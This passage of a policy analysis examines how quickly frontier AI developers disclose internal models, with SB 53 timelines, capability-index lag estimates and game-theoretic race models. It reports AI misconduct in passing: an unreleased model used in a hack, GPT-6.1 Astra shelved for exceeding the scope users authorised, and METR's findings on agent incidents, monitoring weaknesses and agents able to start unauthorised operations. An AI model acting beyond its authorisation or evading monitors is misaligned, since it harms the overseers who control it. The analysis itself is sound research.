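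OpenAI issued the warning voluntarily, saying it wanted to be transparent about a possible shift in capabilities. It told a journalist first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also had reason to look careful so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

The warning contained no test scores. Rivals learned that OpenAI had a model that might be far better at hacking than anything on sale, but they couldn't tell how much better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

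On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest run. Companies seldom reveal how their training is going. A competitor could use these details to estimate how much time OpenAI had lost, which it could not have done from an SB 53 transparency report.

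The July hack also revealed another model. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in the attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Without the hack, outsiders might never have learned of the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised in internal tests. Those tests are the earliest known internal use of the model, and their dates do not appear to be public.

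On 1 September, four weeks before the press report, OpenAI wrote that it had held back large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra" and had restarted one on 28 August. If that run produced GPT-6.1 Astra, a month passed between the restart and the press report. But the post doesn't name the model, so the connection is a guess.

Rivals learned from the press report that OpenAI's next release would be delayed, but the report was much less useful for judging the model. A company can resume using a shelved model internally with tighter controls, so a rival that takes "shelved" to mean "abandoned" could badly misjudge OpenAI's position.

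The public first learned of the mathematics model through its results. In September OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that results it had not formalised could contain errors. OpenAI must have been using the model before the September claim, but no start date seems to be available.

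OpenAI chose to publish these results too. The manuscripts let mathematicians examine the model's work in detail, and they give rivals strong evidence of its mathematical ability. But they reveal little else about the model, and don't show how often it failed, what it cost to run or whether it is also good at hacking.

### What the disclosure rules would have required

How the disclosure rules apply to these models has to be partly inferred, because the developers do not appear to have published when training began.

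Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview mainly to find flaws in their own software, rather than to test the model, so SB 53's public report was probably due when the first partner received the model for that purpose. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, the day it announced the programme. According to Epoch AI, partners were already using the model to find and fix bugs by then. If any of them received it for their own work before 7 April, the report was due on that earlier date.

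Anthropic could therefore have kept Mythos Preview to itself and published nothing, but once it decided to share the model, it probably had to publish. Anthropic says it considered the card important even though the model was not generally available. It also says the card covers tests under its "Frontier Compliance Framework", a name that suggests the company had its legal duties in mind.

OpenAI's duty to report on Astra arose on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first users were a limited group of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". Releasing the model to that first group counted as deployment. Neither the August warning nor the outside safety tests required a report, so the public heard of Astra 27 days before SB 53 required OpenAI to publish anything.

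No known event made a report due for the other two models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release, and publishing the other model's output didn't make the model itself available. A report would have been due if OpenAI had let outside mathematicians use that other model for their own research, or had given GPT-6.1 Astra to partners before shelving it. Otherwise, California would at most have received a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

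The 2023 approach would have produced very different dates if the Commerce Department's draft rule, with its quarterly notices of planned training runs, had been in force throughout. This assumes that each model needed a run of more than 10^26 operations and that each round of questions and answers took 44 days, as in the earlier example.

| Model | First official or press account | Latest likely notice to the government | Answers due |
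|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 15 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | 15 July 2026, if OpenAI had planned the run by then and it counted as a new one | 28 August 2026 |
| Mathematics model | September 2026 | 15 July 2026, if the model needed a large run of its own | 28 August 2026 |

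Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February, so its main training run was almost certainly under way or planned by 15 January. With a notice on that date, the government would have known of the run at least 82 days before the public knew of the model. If Anthropic had already planned the run by 15 October 2025, the government would have known 174 days before the public. For Astra, a notice on 15 July would have come 23 days before OpenAI's warning. A notice on 15 April seems more likely, since the model was well into training by July, and would have come 114 days before the warning.

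In the two best-documented cases, the draft rule would have given the government early notice of the training run, but the government would have learned about the models' hacking abilities much later, possibly after the public had the test results. Anthropic's answers would have been due four days after wide internal use began, when it might have had few results to report. Its next answers would have been due on 29 May, more than seven weeks after it published the system card. OpenAI's answers on Astra would have arrived three weeks after its public warning.

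That is partly because both companies volunteered information. If OpenAI had said nothing before the release, the government would have learned of Astra's abilities from the answers due on 28 August, six days before the release. Officials could also learn about the models by testing them. Government organisations tested Mythos Preview before its launch, and OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra.

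The dates for GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model are much less certain. The name "6.1" suggests that OpenAI trained an existing model further instead of starting from scratch, so OpenAI might have had nothing new to report on a narrow reading of the draft rule. If the run counted as new but OpenAI planned it only after 15 July, the next notice was due on 15 October, more than two weeks after the press reported on the model. A specialised mathematics model could also have been made by giving an existing model far less than 10^26 operations of extra training.

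### What a lag of eight weeks hides

Even a few weeks can matter if models improve quickly. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

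If r is the pace in points a year and L the lag in weeks, the progress that an average lag hides is

G = r × L / 52

METR found that internal models lead public ones by two months on average, so a lag of eight weeks is realistic. At 15 points a year, that lag hides about 2.3 points of progress, and at 14 points a year, about 2.2. Mythos Preview's six-week lag hid about 1.7 points.

Hidden progress has shrunk proportionally less than the lags have. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about 26 weeks, but AI was improving more slowly then, so the lag amounted to only about 4 points of progress. The lag for Mythos Preview was less than a quarter as long but amounted to more than two-fifths as much progress. Epoch warns that its pre-2023 estimates are highly uncertain, so the comparison is rough.

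The lead in the index changes about as quickly as companies disclose their models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that GPT-4 led for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points.

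The scores give a similar figure. In Epoch AI's table, the highest score among generally released models rose from 150.5 in October 2025 (GPT-5 Pro) to 153.4 in November (Gemini 3 Pro), 154.7 in December (GPT-5.2 Pro), 155.9 in February 2026 (GPT-5.3 Codex), 157.9 in March (GPT-5.4 Pro) and 161.3 in April (GPT-5.5 Pro). The increases range from 1.1 to 3.4 points and average about 2.2.

A lag of eight weeks can therefore hide a change of leader. A company that seems to be 2 points behind may already have an undisclosed model that would put it in front. The apparent leader may also have a stronger undisclosed model, in which case the public ranking is correct only by chance. Quarterly reports are slow by this standard, because scores rise by almost 4 points in thirteen weeks, enough for the lead to change nearly twice.

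A more basic limitation of the index is that it mainly ranks released models, so it records the order in which companies release models, not the order in which they develop them. For example, Epoch's table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, almost 17 weeks later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top place in the index on 31 March 2025 with 144.6 points. By then OpenAI had been talking about o3 for more than three months, and o3 scored 147.1 when it was released. OpenAI may have improved o3 in the meantime, but Google's 16-day lead probably reflects release schedules more than which company had the better model.

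Outsiders had even less information in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had the best score among released models, while Anthropic's staff were using the still-secret Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have been ahead, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and presumably already had some version of it running internally in March. Nobody could have used the index to determine which company was ahead, because it can list an unreleased model without scoring it, as it does with Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician.

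Even with full disclosure, a 2-point gap would be hard to measure. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, about five times as wide as the progress hidden by an eight-week lag. A rival that saw every company's internal scores could identify a large lead with some confidence, but might not be able to tell who was ahead when scores were close.

The average pace can also understate how far ahead a particular undisclosed model is. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, so the true figure for those six weeks could be well over 1.7 points. The index also measures general ability, so a model 2 points ahead overall might be much further ahead at hacking.

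A company can also use an undisclosed model to build the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold increase in productivity from Mythos Preview. That doesn't mean research moved four times as fast, since experiments still take time and computing power. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not compress two years of progress into one. If an internal model did double the pace, eight weeks without disclosure would hide about 4.6 points of progress. A rival would then underestimate both the company's lead and how quickly it was growing, which affects how much safety the rival might give up to catch up.

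### METR's access to four companies

METR, an outside organisation, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the exercise to February and March 2026.

METR could look at much more than a model's answers. The companies told it privately about incidents in which their AI agents had misbehaved, and described how they monitored those agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside and found several new weaknesses. SB 53 requires companies to tell California far less than they told METR, which could also check some of the information itself.

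METR kept part of what it learned private. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the arrangement, says that METR prepared a separate private report for each company. METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, seven weeks after the end of March. In its main conclusions, which cover the four companies together, METR says that their internal agents could plausibly have started a small operation without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

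The public therefore learned something about the risks of internal models but little about who was ahead. The average lead of two months over public models doesn't help much, because it could mean two months at every company, or five months at one company and one month at each of the other three, a difference that would matter a great deal to a rival. METR was in a better position to see that difference, much as the Commerce Department was when it collected its survey in 2024. But seven weeks had passed by the time METR published, and a different company would typically have taken the lead in Epoch's index by then.

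The exercise was also voluntary. METR takes no payment for this work but depends on the companies for access, and a developer that wanted to hide a large lead could decline to take part. xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the four. METR still thinks assessing a whole company at intervals is a more promising way to find risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model at its public release. Its website lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, the period in which OpenAI released Astra and shelved GPT-6.1.

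## What race models predict when rivals learn who is ahead

In race models, learning who is ahead can make a race between developers safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on how close the rivals are, how much each would hate to lose, and whether a small advantage is enough to win.

### A race between teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

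A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The other parameter, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, the more capable team wins most races whatever precautions it takes. If μ is 0.1, a reckless team can beat a much more capable one.

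The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Finding it for two teams takes only a few lines.

If both teams know both capabilities, the team that is behind can win only by choosing a level of safety lower than the leader's by more than the gap between them. When the leader chooses s, the most the other team can get by winning is just under s − gap. Letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if

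s − gap ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ gap / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = min(1, gap/e). At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

At the other extreme, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and both choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more dangerous by ε. The expected gain, ε × s × e / μ, equals the expected loss, ε/2, when s = μ/(2e). If that value exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety.

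Both results agree with the paper's formulas. The paper also solves an intermediate case in which each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams, a team of capability c then chooses s = c/(1 + e), capped at 1, so stronger teams are more careful.

To find the average risk for μ = e = 1, note that two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average. With public capabilities the leader's safety equals the gap, so the mean risk of disaster is 2/3. With no information both teams choose 1/2, so the risk is 1/2. The paper's formulas give the following risks for these and two other pairs of values:

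| μ | e | No information | Each team knows only its own capability | Public capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and that teams would be safest if none of them knew any team's capability, including their own. But in the first row, the whole increase comes from each team learning its own capability. Learning the rival's capability as well adds nothing to the average risk, and at e = 1 this holds for every μ up to 1.

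The distinction matters because a disclosure law can affect only what a company knows about its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case in 2013 by pointing out that AI teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is still partly true, since no company knows how much more work a decisive breakthrough would need. But companies now test their own models for months before release, so their situation is closer to the middle column than to the left one. Public information, in the right column, is more dangerous than the middle case in the second row and safer in the third.

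When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes rare as μ grows. When teams also know each other's capability, the winner takes large risks whenever the two are close in capability, however capable both are. Close races also become rarer as μ grows, but more slowly.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams and μ = e = 1, the risk is 0.80 with no information and 0.83 in the other two information conditions. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

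### When a small lead is not decisive

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. Their players are two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and luck plays a part. If one state's c − s exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

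P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m measures how decisive the race is. A margin of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better score wins for certain and the model gives the same results as in 2013.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three information conditions and find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety if they learn they are close. The 2013 formulas show both effects. With e = 1, a leader with capability 0.9 that knows only its own capability chooses s = 0.45, for a risk of 0.55. If it learns that its rival is at 0.2, it can raise its safety to 0.7, and the risk falls to 0.3. If it learns that its rival is at 0.8, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk rises to 0.9.

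Decisiveness determines which effect is larger on average, mostly through its influence on close races. When two rivals are level, lowering safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 percentage points. That is 5 points at m = 20 but only half a point at m = 2. Setting this gain against the extra risk of disaster, as before, gives the safety that two states choose when they know they are level:

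s = min(1, 2 / (m × e))

At e = 0.9, they choose complete safety at m = 2, but safety levels of 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. States that can't see each other's capabilities respond less to a fall in m, because they don't know whether they are in a close race.

In the paper's simulation, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

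Public information may not add much risk even in a decisive race. At the simulation's values of μ and e, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 0.49 for an infinitely decisive race under both public and private information. The added risk therefore appears above m = 6 but nearly disappears when the race is infinitely decisive. It could persist with higher μ or e.

It is hard to say how decisive the race in frontier AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in the early stages of a new field and high when developers are improving a technology they already understand. Leading companies build each model on the last, which suggests a high m. But the lead in Epoch AI's index changes hands often, so a small lead has not won anything lasting so far. That could change if a company expects its next model to automate AI research. A company will also act on its own belief about m, so it may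 cut corners for a small lead that would gain it little.

The paper uses four historical cases to illustrate the argument:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race: high risk | States that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

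In the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000. In the space race, the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to prioritise an American satellite programme that he had allowed to fall behind.

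These cases make the mechanism easier to believe but are weak evidence for it. Each cell of the table has only one example, and other causes could explain the outcomes. States that stayed out of the nuclear race also faced inspections and the threat of retaliation. The American build-up continued after the United States learned how few missiles its rival had, so a false belief about the gap can't have been its only cause.

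### Laggards who gamble

A state that learns it is far behind does not always relax. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which two states gradually learn about a risky technology and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, each state either waits or tries to use the technology. It can try the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The technology is safe at the highest level of knowledge, which gives states a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

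A hostile laggard may accept a larger chance of disaster for a small chance of winning, because it considers a disaster hardly worse than defeat. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it tries its best version now, it has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 86 per cent chance of achieving nothing, in which case it still loses. Count a disaster as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of e. When e = 0.9, its expected loss is 0.9 if it waits and 0.11 + 0.86 × 0.9, or about 0.88, if it tries, so it tries. When e = 0.5, its expected loss is 0.5 if it waits and 0.54 if it tries, so it waits.

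In the full model, the leader also responds to the laggard's position. A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may act sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, both can use a version they understand better, and the overall risk falls. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of success. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard holds back, and an unequal race is safer.

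This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which a wide gap always makes the winner safer. The results differ because a laggard in the 2013 model cannot win by luck. The leader beats it however reckless it is, so its recklessness does no harm. Once a laggard has some chance of finishing first, the risks it takes can cause harm too.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, both sides can always see the gap, so it does not compare secrecy with disclosure. But their result suggests that a report showing a rival far ahead could provoke a desperate company, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues would often expect such a report to calm it. The laggard's reaction would depend on whether it thought it could still win. The draft also considers what happens if states can no longer keep secrets. A leak of the technology itself, rather than just the news of who is ahead, can put a laggard that had given up in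 a position to gamble.

### An example with out-of-date information

In the 2013 and 2023 models, a side knows either its rival's exact capability or only the range it falls in. Neither model covers a side that relies on outdated information. The example below applies the 2013 model's rules to that situation, but it is not a result from either paper.

In an example with e = 1, the leader has a capability of 0.6. Its rival has an undisclosed model at 0.5, but the rival's last released model is at 0.1. The leader judges by the released model, believes it is 0.5 ahead and chooses s = 0.5, so its score is only 0.1.

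The outcome depends on what the rival knows. If it assumes that the leader has seen through the secrecy, it expects a close race and takes no precautions. It then wins with a score of 0.5, and disaster is certain. If it knows that the leader is mistaken, it can choose a safety level just under 0.4 and still win, which makes the risk of disaster about 0.6. With full information on both sides, the leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.1 and won, with a 0.9 risk of disaster.

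The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the rival has no hidden model and really is at 0.1, but the leader believes it has one at 0.5. The leader then cuts its safety to 0.1 and takes a risk of 0.9, although it could have won with a risk of 0.5.

| Rival's true capability | Leader's belief | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Leader | 0.9 |
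| 0.5 | 0.1, and the rival takes no care | 0.5 | Rival | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1, and the rival knows this | 0.5 | Rival | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Leader | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Leader | 0.9 |

A delay in disclosure can therefore raise or lower the risk. The third row is the most favourable case for secrecy. A complacent leader lets its rival win, and the rival takes more care than either would have taken in an open race. This outcome requires the rival to know both the leader's capability and the leader's mistake, and to use that knowledge to be safer. The case for disclosure is clearest in the last row, where the leader gives up safety to beat a model that does not exist.

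A leader is more likely to be unsure than completely mistaken. Suppose it thinks there is some chance p that a hidden model at 0.5 exists, and expects its rival to take no precautions. If it chooses s = 0.5, it wins only when there is no hidden model, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × (1 − p). If it chooses s = 0.1, it always wins and its expected payoff is 0.1. It will therefore choose the safer s = 0.5 unless it puts the chance of a hidden model above 80 per cent. With p at one half, the average risk is 0.75, compared with 0.70 if the leader could learn the truth before choosing. Disclosure therefore has a small benefit, which disappears if a hidden rival would have used the leader's ignorance to be more careful.

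The capability values in this example are chosen for easy arithmetic, and the hidden 0.4 cannot be converted into points on Epoch AI's index.

### Delay in the models of 2026

Economists have since built delay into a race model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only when the best model is more advanced than safety research can handle. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

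In one version of the model, a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed lag L, until it deploys the result. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then race in secret for that long before its rival notices and starts racing too. A longer lag gives it a bigger head start. Fudenberg and Koh find three outcomes:

- If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag.
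- If the danger is moderate, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag.
- If the danger is high enough, they can sustain it at any lag, because racing is unattractive even with a head start.

The longest lag at which pacing works can depend heavily on how dangerous it is for models to be ahead of safety research. If the rate of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead, and the other values come from one of the paper's illustrations, pacing fails at any lag when the rate is below 0.5 and works at any lag when it is 1 or more. Between those rates, the longest lag that works is 0.09 at a rate of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. One unit of time here is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI companies, so we can't tell from these figures whether six weeks is short enough.

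Faster disclosure helps in this model, whereas it often hurts in the 2013 model. The 2013 model has a single round, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. When play continues, each firm can make its restraint depend on the other's, but this works only if it finds out in time that the other has stopped cooperating. Prompt disclosure still doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the disclosure delay.

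The race model also assumes that hidden progress earns no profit and creates no danger until a firm deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, shows that hidden progress can be dangerous before deployment. If a hidden model also speeds up its owner's research, firms have more reason to race in secret, and the longest workable lag would probably be shorter.

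The effect of disclosure can also depend on how quickly it reaches a rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which each firm advances until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, because a firm that stopped would fall behind long before its rival noticed and stopped too. If news travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though each would prefer to stop second.

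If each firm has moderate doubts that its rival would ever stop, somewhat faster news about whether the rival has stopped can make matters worse. Each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so neither wants to go first. An early stop becomes stable again only when the news arrives faster still. A modest improvement in disclosure could therefore do harm even if a larger one would help. However, this result depends on learning whether a rival has stopped, which a report on a new AI model's test scores would not reveal.

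Other recent models disagree about whether rivals would hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the shared cost of a catastrophe cancels out when each side weighs racing against waiting, so only the fear of being beaten affects the choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It uses the same kind of winning curve as Emery-Xu and colleagues, and sets the prize for winning separately from the cost of a disaster. Both this disagreement and the effects of disclosure depend heavily on how much a side loses when its rival wins safely.

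### What the models leave out

In the 2013 and 2023 models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Real companies release several AI systems a year and can change their level of safety between releases. They can also build a reputation, which can affect whether a rival believes their reports or promises to slow down.

All of the main models represent capability as a single number. In practice, a company may lead in mathematics and trail in hacking, and its rival may not know which will matter. Even if both companies published every score, they might disagree about who was ahead, so full disclosure would not exactly reproduce the models' public-information case.

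None of these models includes a regulator that acts on reports, so a report can affect the race only by changing what rivals know. A confidential filing would change nothing in the models, even if in reality it led officials to demand stronger safeguards. The 2013 and 2023 models also take the amount of information as given, though Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that states may choose what to reveal or spy on each other. OpenAI chose to reveal information when it warned about GPT-6 Astra, and a company could time such a warning to discourage a rival.

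In the basic form of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's tests to create danger too, both sides become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. That version fits AI development better, since several companies test powerful models at the same time.

No study appears to have tested these predictions on AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from simple laboratory games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which two players act as companies and choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice raises the chance that a player loses everything it has earned. In the study, advanced language models played the game with more extreme strategies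 than people did, so simulations with them may be a poor guide to how people would behave.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind were driven to develop unsafely, which fits the idea that laggards gamble. But the danger fell only on the player who took the risk, so nobody had to weigh a shared catastrophe. The study varied only the size of that private risk, and it lists transparency among the extensions that researchers still need to test.

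## Arguments over earlier disclosure, and designs that limit what rivals learn

The race models leave out regulators, but most supporters of earlier disclosure want it so that a regulator can act. They argue that a model begins to pose risks when its developer's staff start using it, that a report at release comes too late to deal with those risks, and that officials cannot ask about a model they do not know exists.

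### The case for reporting before release

The first premise depends on what companies let internal models do. Kwon and Casper describe models that can edit experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. They also describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Delaney and colleagues list three harms that could occur without a release: sabotage of the company's own research, misuse by an insider, and theft of the weights. The attack on Hugging Face in July is a real example of harm from an unreleased model. The premise is weaker for theft by outsiders, because Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one.

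Reports at release come too late partly because some models are never released. Internal use also affects later models. A flawed internal model could corrupt its successor's training data before either model has a public report. Internal models also change constantly. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to report.

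That example also counts against simply moving the trigger to first internal use, because staff may gradually go from trying a model out to relying on it, with no clear day on which internal deployment began.

The third premise concerns a circular problem. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could ask a developer for code, training data and weights, but it would first have to know that the developer had something to ask about. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal model for years, in breach of its duty to take part, until a whistleblower or a release exposed it. This is less of a problem with the best-known companies, because there are only a few of them and an official with the power to demand information could ask each one every month about its best model. It is more serious with a newcomer or a company that everyone believes has fallen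 behind.

Kwon and Casper group these problems into three gaps, which they find in the EU rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. They also set out possible remedies, each with a drawback:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Possible remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | A company can call working use "research" | Base duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on | Officials must trust the company's description |
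| One-off assessment | The model changes after its assessment | Require a new assessment after certain test results, uses or incidents | Companies may train models to pass the tests |
| Unequal information | Officials see only what companies send | Require the underlying test data and methods | Officials need secure facilities and expert staff |

They also suggest addressing the first gap with a limit on the total computation a company can use to run a model before the duties apply. That would be easier to check than a description of the model's work, but it might track risk poorly.

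Supporters of earlier disclosure note that other dangerous industries already report early. American nuclear inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. These examples show that governments can handle commercial secrets before a product goes on sale. But AI inspectors would have more to keep up with, because an internal model can change every week, while a nuclear plant runs in much the same way for years.

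Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the value of reporting also depends on whether regulators can properly assess the reports. An office with no engineers might receive an early report on a dangerous model and not recognise the danger.

### Secrecy, racing, theft and wasted effort

Companies object that early reports would reveal their strategy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of how a company allocates its compute, or how an internal model relates to the company's other models, could reveal a new pre-training run to competitors well before release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) rate compute allocation as highly sensitive because it shows a company's resources relative to its competitors' and how productive its research is.

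Companies have acted on this concern. Chan and colleagues report that many frontier developers stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the example of AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, which disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but withheld its training compute in 2025. The index lists trade secrets and the risk of reverse engineering among the reasons for withholding details of compute and architecture.

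The usual way to limit what rivals learn is to give sensitive details to a regulator and publish only a summary. Some companies doubt that governments can keep secrets. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), companies that sell AI to public bodies worried that competitors would learn how their systems worked, and one complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning open to public-records requests. California exempts its internal-use reports from such requests, and New York meant to do the same, so frontier developers have less reason to worry about them, but they still have to trust the regulator's security and staff.

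Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures in confidence, possibly as averages for the whole industry. An average hides less when few companies report. If n companies report and the regulator publishes the average A, a company whose own figure is x can work out the average of its rivals:

R = (n × A − x) / (n − 1)

Suppose five companies report the share of their compute that goes to internal use. The published average is 30 per cent and one company's share is 20 per cent, so that company can calculate that its four rivals average 32.5 per cent. If the published average then rises to 36 per cent while its own share stays the same, it can calculate that the rivals' average has risen to 40 per cent. It cannot tell whether one rival made a large change or all four made smaller ones. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's exact figure from the average.

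Charnock and colleagues also concede that disclosure could intensify a race, because competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own AI research if a company publicly reports a large shift of compute towards internal use. They nevertheless consider the risk "minimal", because more transparency would help regulators and outside experts oversee how companies use internal models.

That reason does not answer the objection, because better oversight might make a race less dangerous but would not stop rivals from speeding up when they saw the figures. Their practical advice is more convincing. They say that if a figure could worsen a race, the company should share it privately with a regulator, or with an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

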